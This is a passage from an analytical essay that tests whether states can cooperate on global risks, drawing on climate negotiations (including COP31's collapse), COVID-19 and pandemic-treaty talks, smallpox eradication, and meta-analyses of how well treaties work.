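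UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering warming projections and spurring renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). This is plausible but hard to test, since almost every country joined and there is no comparison group.

Warming of 2.8°C would do enormous harm, but Bostrom considers it a far smaller threat to civilisation than his imaginary case. Climate change is therefore more useful as evidence of how states handle this kind of problem than as an example of the devastation he has in mind.

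### The collapse in Antalya

The COP31 conference in Antalya, Turkey, overran by almost 50 hours in November 2026 and ended without its main agreement, the Antalya Pact. The dispute was largely about whether to repeat the agreement governments had reached in Dubai in 2023 to "transition away" from fossil fuels. The final draft left out fossil fuels but mentioned capturing and storing carbon, which opponents feared would become an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected the draft, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

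Accounts differ on who was to blame for the collapse of the Antalya pact at COP31. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) says that a small group blocked the language on fossil fuels and a larger group refused to accept a text without it. Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), written for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, blames the European Union for threatening to walk out. It says that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weak funding promises. An Indian think tank quoted in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026) says that Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to the draft of a separate decision on cutting emissions.

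The conference did adopt 46 decisions, as Daily Sabah reported in *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*, though many were procedural. About 80 countries also signed a voluntary pledge for electricity to supply 35 per cent of the world's final energy use by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). No country's emissions depended directly on the pact, but the failure is still striking because governments could not repeat a promise they had made three years earlier. It also owes a lot to the rule that the conference decides by consensus, which lets a few oil-dependent countries block what most of the others want.

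### Free-riding and climate clubs

The most common explanation for weak climate agreements is free-riding. Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* that Kyoto failed because it had no credible way to enforce participation or compliance. A country that missed its target had to punish itself by accepting a stricter one later, and it could avoid that by leaving the treaty, as Canada did eight years after the book came out. On this account, Paris attracted nearly every country because it required so little of them.

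The economist William Nordhaus accepted this diagnosis and proposed a remedy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Club members would charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions at home and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would serve the same purpose as the trade limits in the ozone treaty. He tested the idea in a model that divides the world into 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent.

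Without a tariff, no club that made more than minimal cuts was stable. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of around 3 per cent was enough to bring in nearly every region, but at $100, even a 10 per cent tariff could not sustain a large club. If each further tonne costs steadily more to cut than the last, the total cost of cutting rises with the square of the carbon price, so by a rough calculation a member pays about 16 times as much at $100 as at $25. A given tariff costs an outsider the same at both prices, so it offsets less of the cost of joining at the higher one.

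The members' threat is credible in this model because a small tariff usually benefits the countries that impose it, by pushing down the price of what they import. But the model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, which is doubtful after recent trade wars. Nordhaus's own results also suggest that a club could not sustain a carbon price anywhere near the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, which the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at about $190 in 2023.

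Since January 2026 the European Union has applied a narrower measure, charging importers of steel, cement and a few other goods for the carbon emitted in making them. Chatterjee and Kung list this charge among the developing countries' complaints in Antalya.

### Conflict at home

Some political scientists think the free-riding account misidentifies the obstacle. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with policymakers. They reasoned that if free-riding drove climate policy, governments would make their efforts depend on those of others, and would do little without a treaty that prevented free-riding. They found weak evidence for either prediction. For example, Kyoto came into force after the United States had rejected it, and many governments adopted climate policies without any assurance that others would.

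They argue that the decisive conflict is within countries. Climate policy creates losers, such as coal miners, oil companies and households with high fuel bills, and winners, such as makers of wind turbines. A government's policy depends on which side has more influence over it, whatever other governments do. According to E-International Relations, Jeff Colgan and his colleagues also reject the view that climate change is a collective action problem.

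American policy fits this account well. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. The party in the White House changed over those years, but the country's share of the global benefit from its own emissions cuts hardly did, and neither did other countries' opportunities to free-ride.

Surveys also suggest that voters care less about free-riding than the theory implies. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2014) found little support for the idea that a country should do less when others do less, though many people favoured punishing countries that lagged behind. *Commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, 2019) reported experiments in the United States and China in which learning about other countries' failures to meet their commitments did not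 much reduce support for the agreement.

In a published reply, *Comment*, Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) argue that models of collective action don't imply either of the two predictions, that governments will copy one another and that they will do nothing without a treaty. The ten-country game already showed that such models needn't predict copying, because each country gained by refusing to cut emissions, no matter what the others did.

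A small change to the game shows the second. Suppose that a country can cut as many units as it likes. Each unit still gives every country a benefit of 1, but cutting *q* units costs q²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Once a country has cut *q* units, the next costs it about *q* and brings it 1, so it stops after one unit, whatever the others do. All ten countries then act without a treaty and none reacts to the others, as Aklin and Mildenberger observed. Each ends up with a net benefit of 9.5, compared with 50 if every country had cut ten units.

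Kennard and Schnakenberg seem to be right that climate policy without reciprocity doesn't refute the free-riding account. But their reply makes the account harder to test, because it becomes compatible with a good deal of national action. Both explanations can be true, since free-riding would limit how much any government wants to do, and domestic conflict would decide whether it does even that much. No one has shown how large each effect is, but the changes in American policy suggest that domestic conflict matters a great deal.

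Whether climate change is a tragedy of the commons affects the case for a global guardian. If it is, a classic remedy is a rule imposed from above, as the political theorist Peter Levine notes in *what if climate change isn't a tragedy of the commons?* If the main obstacle is domestic, governments could make progress without an enforcer above them by compensating coal regions or building up industries that gain from clean energy. A guardian could still override the people who stand to lose, but that would be an argument for overruling domestic politics, which is separate from the incapacity premise.

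### Cheap solar power and batteries

Technology has improved the outlook more than anything else has, with little help from any strong treaty. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly a fifth each time total world production has doubled, so after ten doublings a panel costs about 11 per cent of what it did. Battery packs cost more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010 and about $110 in 2025. According to UNEP, solar and wind power have grown more since the Paris Agreement than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted.

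Governments made solar power cheap without coordinating very much. Gregory Nemet's *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019) describes how American researchers developed the technology, German subsidies created a large market from 2000 onwards, and Chinese companies learned to manufacture panels at huge scale. German electricity customers paid for much of the early learning, which has benefited the whole world. A strict free-riding theory would not have predicted such generosity, although Germany also hoped to build an export industry. China's motives were largely industrial, and it now accounts for half of the emissions that renewable power and electric vehicles avoid worldwide, according to the Global Carbon Project.

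If new technology reduced the cost of cutting emissions in the original ten-country game from 4 to 0.9, every country would cut whatever the others did, and the dilemma would disappear. In much of the world, new solar power is already cheaper than new coal power, even without counting the climate benefits.

Cheap solar panels do much less to cut emissions from steel, cement, aviation and farming. Energy demand can also grow faster than the supply of clean energy, as in India, where fossil emissions will probably rise by 4.4 per cent in 2026. The Global Carbon Project concludes that clean energy is still not growing fast enough to bring a lasting decline in emissions.

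### The four questions

Climate agreements called for more restraint than the other treaties discussed so far. Every government would have to change how its people heat their homes, travel and make things, and oil exporters would have to give up much of their income. A government that breaks its promises gets cheaper energy in the short term and suffers only a small part of the damage it causes. This makes the climate a much harder test of cooperation than ozone was.

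States have failed this test by their own standard, since current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming and the Paris goal is well below 2°C. Emissions are still at about their highest level ever, but their growth has slowed by about half, and expected warming has fallen by several tenths of a degree since 2019. This supports a weaker version of the incapacity premise, that states do cooperate, but too slowly and too little, on problems where each gains by delay.

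National policies and the falling price of clean energy have probably cut emissions more than the treaties have. Kyoto may have cut its members' emissions by a few per cent, and the effect of Paris is unknown. The lower prices should last, because a new government can repeal a subsidy but cannot reverse the drop in the cost of making solar panels.

Climate diplomacy came close to collapse in 2001, when the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol and left it dependent on Russia. Near misses are harder to identify in the climate itself, because damage builds up gradually and some of it, such as the loss of ice sheets, may be irreversible before anyone can be sure it has begun. Luck helped here too, since, as Bostrom points out, fossil fuels could have been more abundant and clean energy more expensive or harder to develop. Governments would then have had to rely much more on agreements like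 Kyoto and Paris.

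## COVID-19 and the effort to prepare for the next pandemic

Governments had a stronger selfish reason to control COVID-19 than to cut carbon emissions, because a country that stopped the spread protected its own people within weeks. They also faced the same threat at almost the same time. Many still reacted late and then competed for masks and vaccines. Scientists, however, developed the vaccines faster than almost anyone had predicted.

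The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in *World health statistics 2026* that 22.1 million more people died from 2020 to 2023 than past trends would have predicted. Governments reported only 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths. The larger number includes COVID-19 deaths that nobody attributed to the virus and deaths caused by disrupted health care. A separate study, *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates*, put excess deaths at 9.97 million in 2021, the worst year, close to WHO's 10.4 million. WHO's total for the four years is roughly 0.3 per cent of the world's population, about a fiftieth of Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation.

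### The warning in January 2020

The International Health Regulations, in force since 2007, are a binding agreement on how states report outbreaks. A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency. WHO's members asked for an independent review of how the system had worked, and the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response published *COVID-19* in 2021. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led the panel, which reconstructed the early weeks as follows.

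| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices about unexplained pneumonia |
| 31 December | WHO learns of the outbreak from Taiwan, from a disease-tracking website and from its own office in China, which had seen a public bulletin |
| 3 January 2020 | China gives WHO information on 44 cases, after WHO has asked for it |
| 5 January | WHO alerts all governments |
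| 11 January | The virus's genome becomes public |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm that the virus spreads between people |
| 23 January | Wuhan locks down |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries |

The Independent Panel thought the outbreak had probably qualified as an emergency by 22 January, when WHO's expert committee first met and split on the question. The panel blamed much of the delay on the regulations, which require WHO to verify reports step by step and keep them confidential. It also thought WHO should have told governments to assume that the virus was spreading between people until evidence showed otherwise.

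The panel said it did not want to assign blame, and it treated China more gently than other accounts do. Police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease. The Associated Press reported in June 2020 that WHO officials had praised China in public while complaining privately that it was withholding information. Shengjie Lai and his colleagues (2020) estimated in *Nature* that China would have had 66 per cent fewer cases by the end of February if it had imposed its controls a week earlier, and 95 per cent fewer if it had imposed them three weeks earlier. China has still not given WHO's experts all the data they want on where the virus came from.

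Governments have reason to hesitate before reporting an outbreak, because other countries may cut off travel and trade. Suppose a government finds an unusual cluster of pneumonia and thinks it has a 1 in 20 chance of becoming an epidemic. Reporting it costs the country 5 units in lost trade whether or not an epidemic follows. If one does, the early warning saves the country 40 and the rest of the world 400. The country's expected gain from reporting is only 2, which is less than the cost, while the rest of the world's is 20. Other countries could therefore easily afford to compensate it. In practice, when South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of governments banned flights from southern Africa within days.

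### The lost month

When WHO declared the emergency on 30 January 2020, its expert committee believed that countries could still interrupt the spread of the virus. Most did little until March, and the Independent Panel called February "a lost month". It said governments held back because they did not appreciate how serious the threat was and because waiting seemed less harmful than acting while the danger was uncertain.

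Free-riding doesn't explain this well, since a government that delayed mostly harmed its own citizens. The panel looked closely at 28 countries and found that those that acted early and on many fronts did much better. Its examples of aggressive containment included South Korea, Vietnam, New Zealand and Singapore. Several Asian governments had built new systems for handling outbreaks after the SARS epidemic of 2003. The panel's further claim, that action in February could have prevented the pandemic, is harder to support because people without symptoms were spreading the virus and most countries could not yet test widely.

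Governments had also never carried out most of the recommendations on pandemics that at least 11 high-level panels and commissions had made in 16 reports since 2009. In 2016, one commission proposed spending an extra $4.5 billion a year on preparation, and estimated that pandemics could cost more than $6 trillion over the century.

Once the virus had spread, governments competed for supplies. By March 2020 factories could meet only about 60 per cent of the need for protective equipment, and by April 75 countries had restricted exports of medical supplies or medicines. Each restriction helped protect a country's own nurses and doctors, but together the restrictions made supplies harder for everyone to buy.

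### A vaccine in eleven months

Scientists cooperated much better than governments did. The Independent Panel records that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced nearly the whole genome by 2 January, and that a laboratory in Shanghai submitted a complete sequence to an open database on 5 January. The sequence became public on 11 January, when the Shanghai scientist Zhang Yongzhen agreed to let an Australian colleague, Edward Holmes, post it online. Chinese officials had told laboratories not to publish without permission, and they closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" on 12 January.

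Vaccine developers started work within days of the genome's publication. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which governments and foundations had set up after the Ebola epidemic in west Africa, was supporting vaccine projects by 20 January, when there were fewer than 600 known cases. In April 2020, experts thought 12 to 18 months was an optimistic estimate for a vaccine. Britain gave the first dose outside a trial on 8 December, less than eleven months after the genome was published.

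Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated that vaccines had prevented 14.4 million deaths by 8 December 2021, based on officially reported deaths, or 19.8 million, based on excess deaths. They fitted a model of the epidemic to deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, and then ran it again without vaccines. They assumed that governments and the public would have taken the same precautions without vaccines. Both would probably have been more careful, so the true number may be lower, but it is very unlikely to be small.

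Much of this success did not require governments to agree on anything. The United States had spent $14 billion on vaccines, treatments and tests by November 2020, mainly to protect Americans, and the results turned out to be useful everywhere. German subsidies for solar power also benefited other countries. When WHO set up a pool in May 2020 for companies to share patents and know-how, 41 countries supported it in principle, but a year later nobody had contributed anything.

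### Who got the doses

By the spring of 2021, rich countries including Canada, Britain and the United States had secured enough vaccine to cover their populations twice, while fewer than 1 per cent of people in the poorest countries had received a single dose. Some over-ordering made sense in 2020, because nobody knew which vaccines would work and the early orders helped pay for factories. By 2021 rich governments knew which vaccines worked, but they still kept their priority for deliveries.

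WHO and its partners had created COVAX, a shared purchasing scheme, to prevent this. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses to 190 countries by the end of 2021, but delivered its billionth only in January 2022. Its initial funding came too late to secure supplies, manufacturers missed their commitments, and India, where COVAX's main supplier was based, stopped exporting vaccine during its own epidemic. COVAX closed at the end of 2023, two years after its original deadline, having delivered nearly 2 billion doses.

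COVAX still mattered greatly to the countries that depended on it. *COVID-19 Vaccines*, a study of how efficient and fair the first vaccinations were, cites a finding that 66 per cent of the 625 million doses that had reached WHO's African region by June 2022 came through COVAX. But the 625 million doses were only 40 per cent of what the region needed to vaccinate 70 per cent of its people.

Watson and colleagues also estimated how many more deaths vaccines would have prevented if every country had met WHO's target of fully vaccinating 40 per cent of eligible people by the end of 2021. The table uses their estimates based on excess deaths.

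| Countries by income | Fully vaccinated by 8 December 2021 | Deaths that vaccines prevented | Further deaths prevented at 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 69% | 8.0 million | About 20 |
| Upper-middle | 50% | 4.2 million | 51,000 |
| Lower-middle | 30% | 7.4 million | 348,000 |
| Low | 4% | 0.2 million | 200,000 |
| All | 38% | 19.8 million | 599,000 |

Meeting COVAX's lower target of 20 per cent in the poorer countries it served would have prevented about 157,000 more deaths. These scenarios increase each country's vaccinations but keep their timing over the year, so they leave out most of the benefit of starting earlier. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* modelled earlier doses in 20 low- and lower-middle-income countries. If those countries had vaccinated as fast as rich ones, they could have avoided 54 to 94 per cent of their deaths during the early months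 of vaccination. Even with no extra doses, starting as early as rich countries could have prevented 6 to 50 per cent of these deaths.

Unequal distribution therefore probably led to at least several hundred thousand deaths. Rich countries' purchases were one cause, but some poorer countries also struggled to deliver the doses they had, and many people did not want them.

### Between states or inside them?

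Excess death rates varied widely between countries. *Global age-sex-specific mortality* estimates that Bulgaria averaged about 521 excess deaths per 100,000 people a year in 2020 and 2021, while Japan, New Zealand and five other places had fewer deaths than in normal times. The yearly rate for south-east Asia, east Asia and Oceania was about 24. If the whole world had matched it, there would have been a little under 4 million excess deaths in those two years instead of 16 million. Many countries could not have matched it, and China's low death rate, which dominates the regional figure, ended when the government dropped its controls in December 2022. Still, the differences suggest that national decisions mattered more than vaccine sharing, at least until 2022.

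Official measures of preparedness did not predict these differences. The United States ranked first on the Global Health Security Index, an academic rating of countries' readiness for epidemics, but more than a million Americans died of COVID-19. The Independent Panel concluded that such scores neglected political leadership and trust in government. The United States had scored zero on the index's measure of public confidence in government.

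Thomas Bollyky and his colleagues (2022) tested this more thoroughly in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, which compared infections and deaths in 177 countries up to September 2021. Preparedness scores had no meaningful association with infection rates. Countries where people trusted their government, and especially where they trusted one another, had fewer infections. If the link is causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have reduced the world's infections by about 13 per cent, and doing the same for trust between people would have reduced them by about 40 per cent.

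Trusting societies also tend to be less corrupt and more equal, and a survey cannot show which of these traits kept infections down. Jorge Ledesma and his colleagues (2023), some of whom work on the Global Health Security Index, also defended its scores. They used excess deaths, adjusted for the age of each population, and found that better-prepared countries did have lower death rates.

Their adjustment addresses a real problem, because poor countries have young populations and fail to record many deaths. Watson and colleagues estimated that low-income countries had about 37,000 deaths by December 2021 when they used reported deaths, and 1.1 million when they used excess deaths. A simple comparison of preparedness scores with reported deaths can therefore make unprepared countries look successful. Bollyky's group had tried to correct for missing cases and mainly studied infections, so preparation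 may have helped countries keep patients alive without helping them stop the spread.

Both studies attribute much of the failure to problems within states. This makes COVID-19 weaker evidence for the incapacity premise, which is about states failing to coordinate with each other. But late reporting, export bans and vaccine hoarding do support it.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

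World leaders announced plans for a pandemic treaty in March 2021, and negotiators agreed on a text in April 2025. NZ Herald's *WHO countries strike landmark agreement on tackling future pandemics* describes how a dispute over vaccine technology nearly held it up. Countries with large drug industries refused to accept compulsory transfers of technology to poorer countries, so the text requires any transfer to be "mutually agreed". WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025.

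They did so by postponing the hardest question. Under the agreement, countries will quickly share dangerous viruses and bacteria and their genetic sequences, and manufacturers will share the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments, but the rules for this exchange were left to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Skai's Greek report *Η ανθρωπότητα είναι απροετοίμαστη για την επόμενη πανδημία* explains that the agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect but will not open for signature until the annex is finished. No country has therefore been able to sign or ratify it.

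Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline. According to Hindustan Times' *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*, developing countries want every company that uses shared samples or sequences to register and sign an enforceable contract with WHO. Richer countries want sharing to be fast, in some versions anonymous, and resist compulsory contracts for everyone. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would give WHO access to 20 per cent of their production in a pandemic, at least half of it free, but negotiators still have to define in the annex who those manufacturers are.

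The two sides are partly arguing about timing. Once a country has put a sequence online, it has nothing left to bargain with, so it wants a promise before sharing it. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that African countries have proposed a "federated model". Samples and data would stay in national or regional hands, and manufacturers would have to sign contracts before using them. This would give poorer countries leverage, but it might slow the kind of research that followed Zhang's open release of the genome.

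States have solved a smaller version of this problem before. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with WHO around 2007 because it could not afford the vaccines that companies made from them. It took WHO's members until 2011 to agree on a framework for pandemic influenza, under which companies that receive samples promise part of their future production.

The latest round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) says that members still aim to finish by their May 2027 assembly. Clark and Johnson Sirleaf had called the failure to agree by the 2026 assembly deeply regrettable.

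Governments have managed one narrower reform, amending the International Health Regulations in 2024 to create a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert than the one WHO issued in January 2020. The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025.

### American withdrawal and the money

In January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO and pulled it out of the talks on the Pandemic Agreement. The American government says the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, an article from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement. The United States also rejected the amended regulations. Argentina has announced its departure from WHO.

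The United States had been WHO's largest funder. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and dismissed many of its staff. The remaining members agreed to raise their compulsory contributions by 20 per cent, which covers only part of the loss. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022 to help poorer countries prepare, started with about $2 billion, though WHO and the World Bank had estimated that these countries needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in international funding.

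### Smallpox and the last country

WHO's greatest success, the eradication of smallpox, came during the Cold War. The disease killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. The Soviet Union proposed eradicating it in 1958, and the main campaign began in 1967 under an American, Donald Henderson. The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States gave money and experts. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The campaign cost about $300 million, most of it paid by the affected countries, and it saves the world more than $1 billion a year.

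Barrett explains in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) why eradication creates unusual incentives. Every country has to keep vaccinating until the disease has disappeared everywhere, and then all of them can stop for good. Suppose each of ten countries loses 10 units to smallpox deaths and vaccination, and can eliminate the disease at home for 4. If nine have already done so, the tenth gains 6 by eliminating it too, whereas in the pollution game the tenth country gained 3 by refusing to cooperate. Even if elimination would cost the tenth country 15, the others would gain 90 together, so they could easily cover its loss of 5.

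A country still has little reason to start eradicating a disease if it expects another country to fail, and each donor can leave the others to pay. Barrett notes that most rich countries gave the smallpox campaign very little. Good incentives are also not always enough. The campaign to eradicate polio began in 1988 with a target date of 2000 and has still not finished.

Countries could not expect to eradicate COVID-19 as they had smallpox. Smallpox had no animal host, almost always caused a visible rash, and could be stopped by a vaccine that protected people for years. The virus that causes COVID-19 also infects animals, people without symptoms spread it, and vaccine protection against infection fades. Countries such as New Zealand that eliminated COVID-19 at home had to keep their borders nearly closed, and they reopened because the rest of the world was not going to eliminate it.

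### The four questions

The response to COVID-19 required governments to report bad news early, spend money on a danger that might not come, and share some of the first vaccines with other countries. Governments that refused could avoid losing trade and protect their own voters sooner. Protecting their own voters sooner was probably the harder advantage to give up, because few leaders could have defended sending vaccines abroad while old people at home were dying.

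States failed to contain the virus, and over 20 million people died. Vaccines may have prevented as many deaths in a single year. The slow preparation for the next pandemic is harder to excuse, because governments now know how much harm one can do. More than five years after they announced plans for a treaty, they have not agreed on rules for sharing samples of a virus that could cross the world in days. This supports the version of the incapacity premise that fits climate change, that states cooperate too slowly.

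Drug companies and scientists produced the vaccines with national money, and no authority above states made them do it. They were also partly lucky, because the virus turned out to be a fairly easy target, whereas researchers still have no vaccine for HIV after four decades of work. Governments may not keep funding vaccine research, though the knowledge will last. In August 2025 the American health department cancelled about $500 million of vaccine projects using mRNA, the technology behind two of the most effective COVID-19 vaccines.

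The nearest miss was SARS in 2003, which infected 8,096 people and killed 774, almost one in ten, before countries stopped it by isolating patients. Isolation worked because people with SARS did not pass it on until several days after they fell ill. COVID-19 spread before symptoms appeared but killed fewer than one in a hundred of the people it infected. A virus that kills as often as SARS and spreads before symptoms like COVID-19 could arise naturally or be made in a weapons laboratory. The smallpox campaign also almost didn't happen, because WHO's members approved its budget in 1966 by only two votes.

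## What separates the successes from the failures

The seven cases range from the ozone layer, where governments solved almost the whole problem, to a pandemic they failed to contain. The table compares them on six features that might explain the different outcomes. The cost of restraint is what a government gives up by keeping a rule, and the gain from cheating is what it gets by breaking the rule while others keep it. Feedback is how soon governments learn that someone has broken the rule or that the danger has grown.

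| Case | Cost of restraint | Gain from cheating | Ease of verification | States that matter most | Substitutes | Speed of feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War between states | Low for most | Sometimes land, often a loss | Easy | All, but a few great powers for the largest wars | Small land seizures, proxy wars | Days | Probably fewer wars, but no proof that a very large one is less likely |
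| Nuclear non-use | Low against a nuclear rival, higher against others | Very little against a nuclear rival | Very easy | Nine | Conventional weapons | Minutes | No use since 1945, several near misses |
| Arms control | Moderate | Usually modest | Easy for ships and silos, hard for warheads | Two, now three | Weapons the treaty leaves out | Months or years | Warheads 83 per cent below their peak, most treaties over |
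| Biological weapons | Low for most | Uncertain | Very hard | Perhaps dozens | Nuclear weapons, for a few | Over a decade | No proven use in war since 1945, one enormous violation |
| Ozone layer | Low in the end | Small | Fairly easy, from air samples | All | Good | Years for a banned gas, decades for ozone | Nearly complete success |
| Climate change | High | Cheaper energy | Fairly easy | About 20 for most emissions | Good for electricity, poor for steel and aviation | Decades | Emissions near their highest ever |
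| COVID-19 | High | Trade, and earlier vaccines for voters | Hard for early outbreaks | All for reporting, a few for vaccines | None before vaccines | Weeks | Over 20 million deaths, vaccines within a year |

Several entries are judgement calls, especially those on cost. Someone who gave more weight to the speed of the vaccines than to the deaths would rank COVID-19 higher.

### The features that go with success

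The clearest successes are protecting the ozone layer and the non-use of nuclear weapons, and the clearest failures are climate change and the containment of COVID-19. Governments succeeded where restraint required little sacrifice and they had little to gain by cheating. They failed where restraint required a large sacrifice and a government that cheated could benefit its own voters immediately. These two factors largely measure the same thing, because most of what a government gains by cheating is the sacrifice it avoids, so they shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence.

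The cases in between fit this pattern reasonably well. Most weapons that governments gave up by treaty were surplus or unwanted. The Soviet Union did want biological weapons, and it cheated on the treaty banning them.

The number of states that must cooperate explains very little. Protecting the ozone layer required every country's help and succeeded, whereas about 20 governments could cut most of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and have not done so. Fast feedback didn't help much either. In early 2020 governments could watch Covid infections rise abroad from week to week, and many still waited before acting.

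Verification doesn't separate the successes from the failures, since climate cooperation is among the failures even though anyone can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns. Verification matters most when one side's secret cheating would endanger the other, which is why arms control depended on it. It also affects how long cheating lasts, which is why illegal CFC-11 production was discovered much sooner than the Soviet biological weapons programme.

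Harmless substitutes made it cheaper to protect the ozone layer, but in arms control, substitutes mostly helped governments get round the rules. For example, navies that had accepted limits on battleships built cruisers instead.

The main exceptions to the pattern are precautions that required little sacrifice but that governments did not take. Russia and the United States still keep many missiles on high alert, and governments have spent far less on pandemic preparation than expert panels asked for. Few voters notice when such precautions work, because nothing happens, whereas the ozone negotiators could point to a hole over Antarctica. Success therefore seems to almost always require that restraint involve little sacrifice, but that alone is not enough.

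### What the pooled studies of treaties found

There is much more evidence on treaties. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties between more than two countries. Only 82 gave enough detail to be combined statistically in a meta-analysis, and these produced 199 estimates covering 53 treaties. The researchers judged only two of the 82 to be at serious risk of bias. They considered a single average for all treaties "not informative", so the useful results are the comparisons between policy areas.

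Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved what their members intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction, and some may have done harm. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful associations of any treaty, including a rise in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

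Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only feature of treaty design that seemed likely to make a treaty more effective. Poirier and Hoffman give financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated by more countries tended to have smaller effects, though the evidence for this was only suggestive. Writing for Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for a world parliament, Hoffman reports that effects were much smaller at ratification than at signing, and absent once a treaty was legally in force.

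Trade treaties worked with or without enforcement clauses, Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus in *Do International Treaties Work?* *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* suggests a reason. Members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions, so a country that breaks a promise can lose what it received in return. The article contrasts this with human rights treaties, under which a government gains or loses little when another breaks a promise.

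This distinction also helps reconcile the finding on transparency with the history of arms control. Information about cheating is useful when somebody has a reason to act on it. If Washington caught Moscow building banned missiles, Washington could respond by building its own. When a committee reports that a government tortures prisoners, other governments seldom have a comparable reason to respond.

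The finding on enforcement fits the ozone treaty, which had trade limits, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no workable penalty. Kyoto fits less well because it had a penalty, although Canada escaped it by withdrawing.

### Doubts about the pooled results

A result of "no measurable effect" is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds. Poirier and Hoffman say that many of these treaties either did not work or "have been insufficiently studied". The 53 treaties are also only about one in 5,000 of the more than 250,000 that exist, and researchers tend to study the ones they can get data on.

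Another difficulty is that the team compared studies of very different things by converting their results to Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose two studies find that a treaty cut pollution by 7 per cent, one with a standard error of 2 points and the other with a standard error of 7. Their Z-statistics are 3.5 and 1, so the same effect looks solid in one study and negligible in the other. Trade researchers have figures for thousands of pairs of countries over many years, which tends to shrink standard errors and may explain part of trade treaties' advantage. Even so, the economist Andrew Rose found in 2004 that membership of the world trade system seemed to do little for trade, though most later estimates have been more favourable.

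The method is least suited to the treaties that matter most for civilisation. The Montreal Protocol has no non-members left to compare with its members. Yearly data can't show the effect of a treaty meant to prevent a nuclear war or an engineered plague, because neither has happened.

The result on enforcement could mislead in either direction. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that governments keep most treaties because the treaties require little that governments would not have done anyway. If governments accept penalties only when they expect to comply, penalties will look more effective than they are, but if governments insist on penalties where cheating is tempting, the bias runs the other way. The result also depends on how enforcement is defined. The protocol *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which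 set out plans for such a review in advance, counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, along with fines and legal penalties. It also listed enforcement among the planned comparisons, which makes it less likely that researchers tested many treaty features and reported only the one that worked.

*Peace Rules!*, a 2025 working paper by Eslava, Esteves and Rohner, covers 1850 to 2014 and finds that surges in treaty-making protected small countries from wars with stronger ones. To separate cause from effect, the economists used worldwide shifts in the number of treaties, which any one pair of countries can hardly influence. Their result suggests that treaties can improve security, but it concerns unequal pairs of states and so has little bearing on war between great powers.

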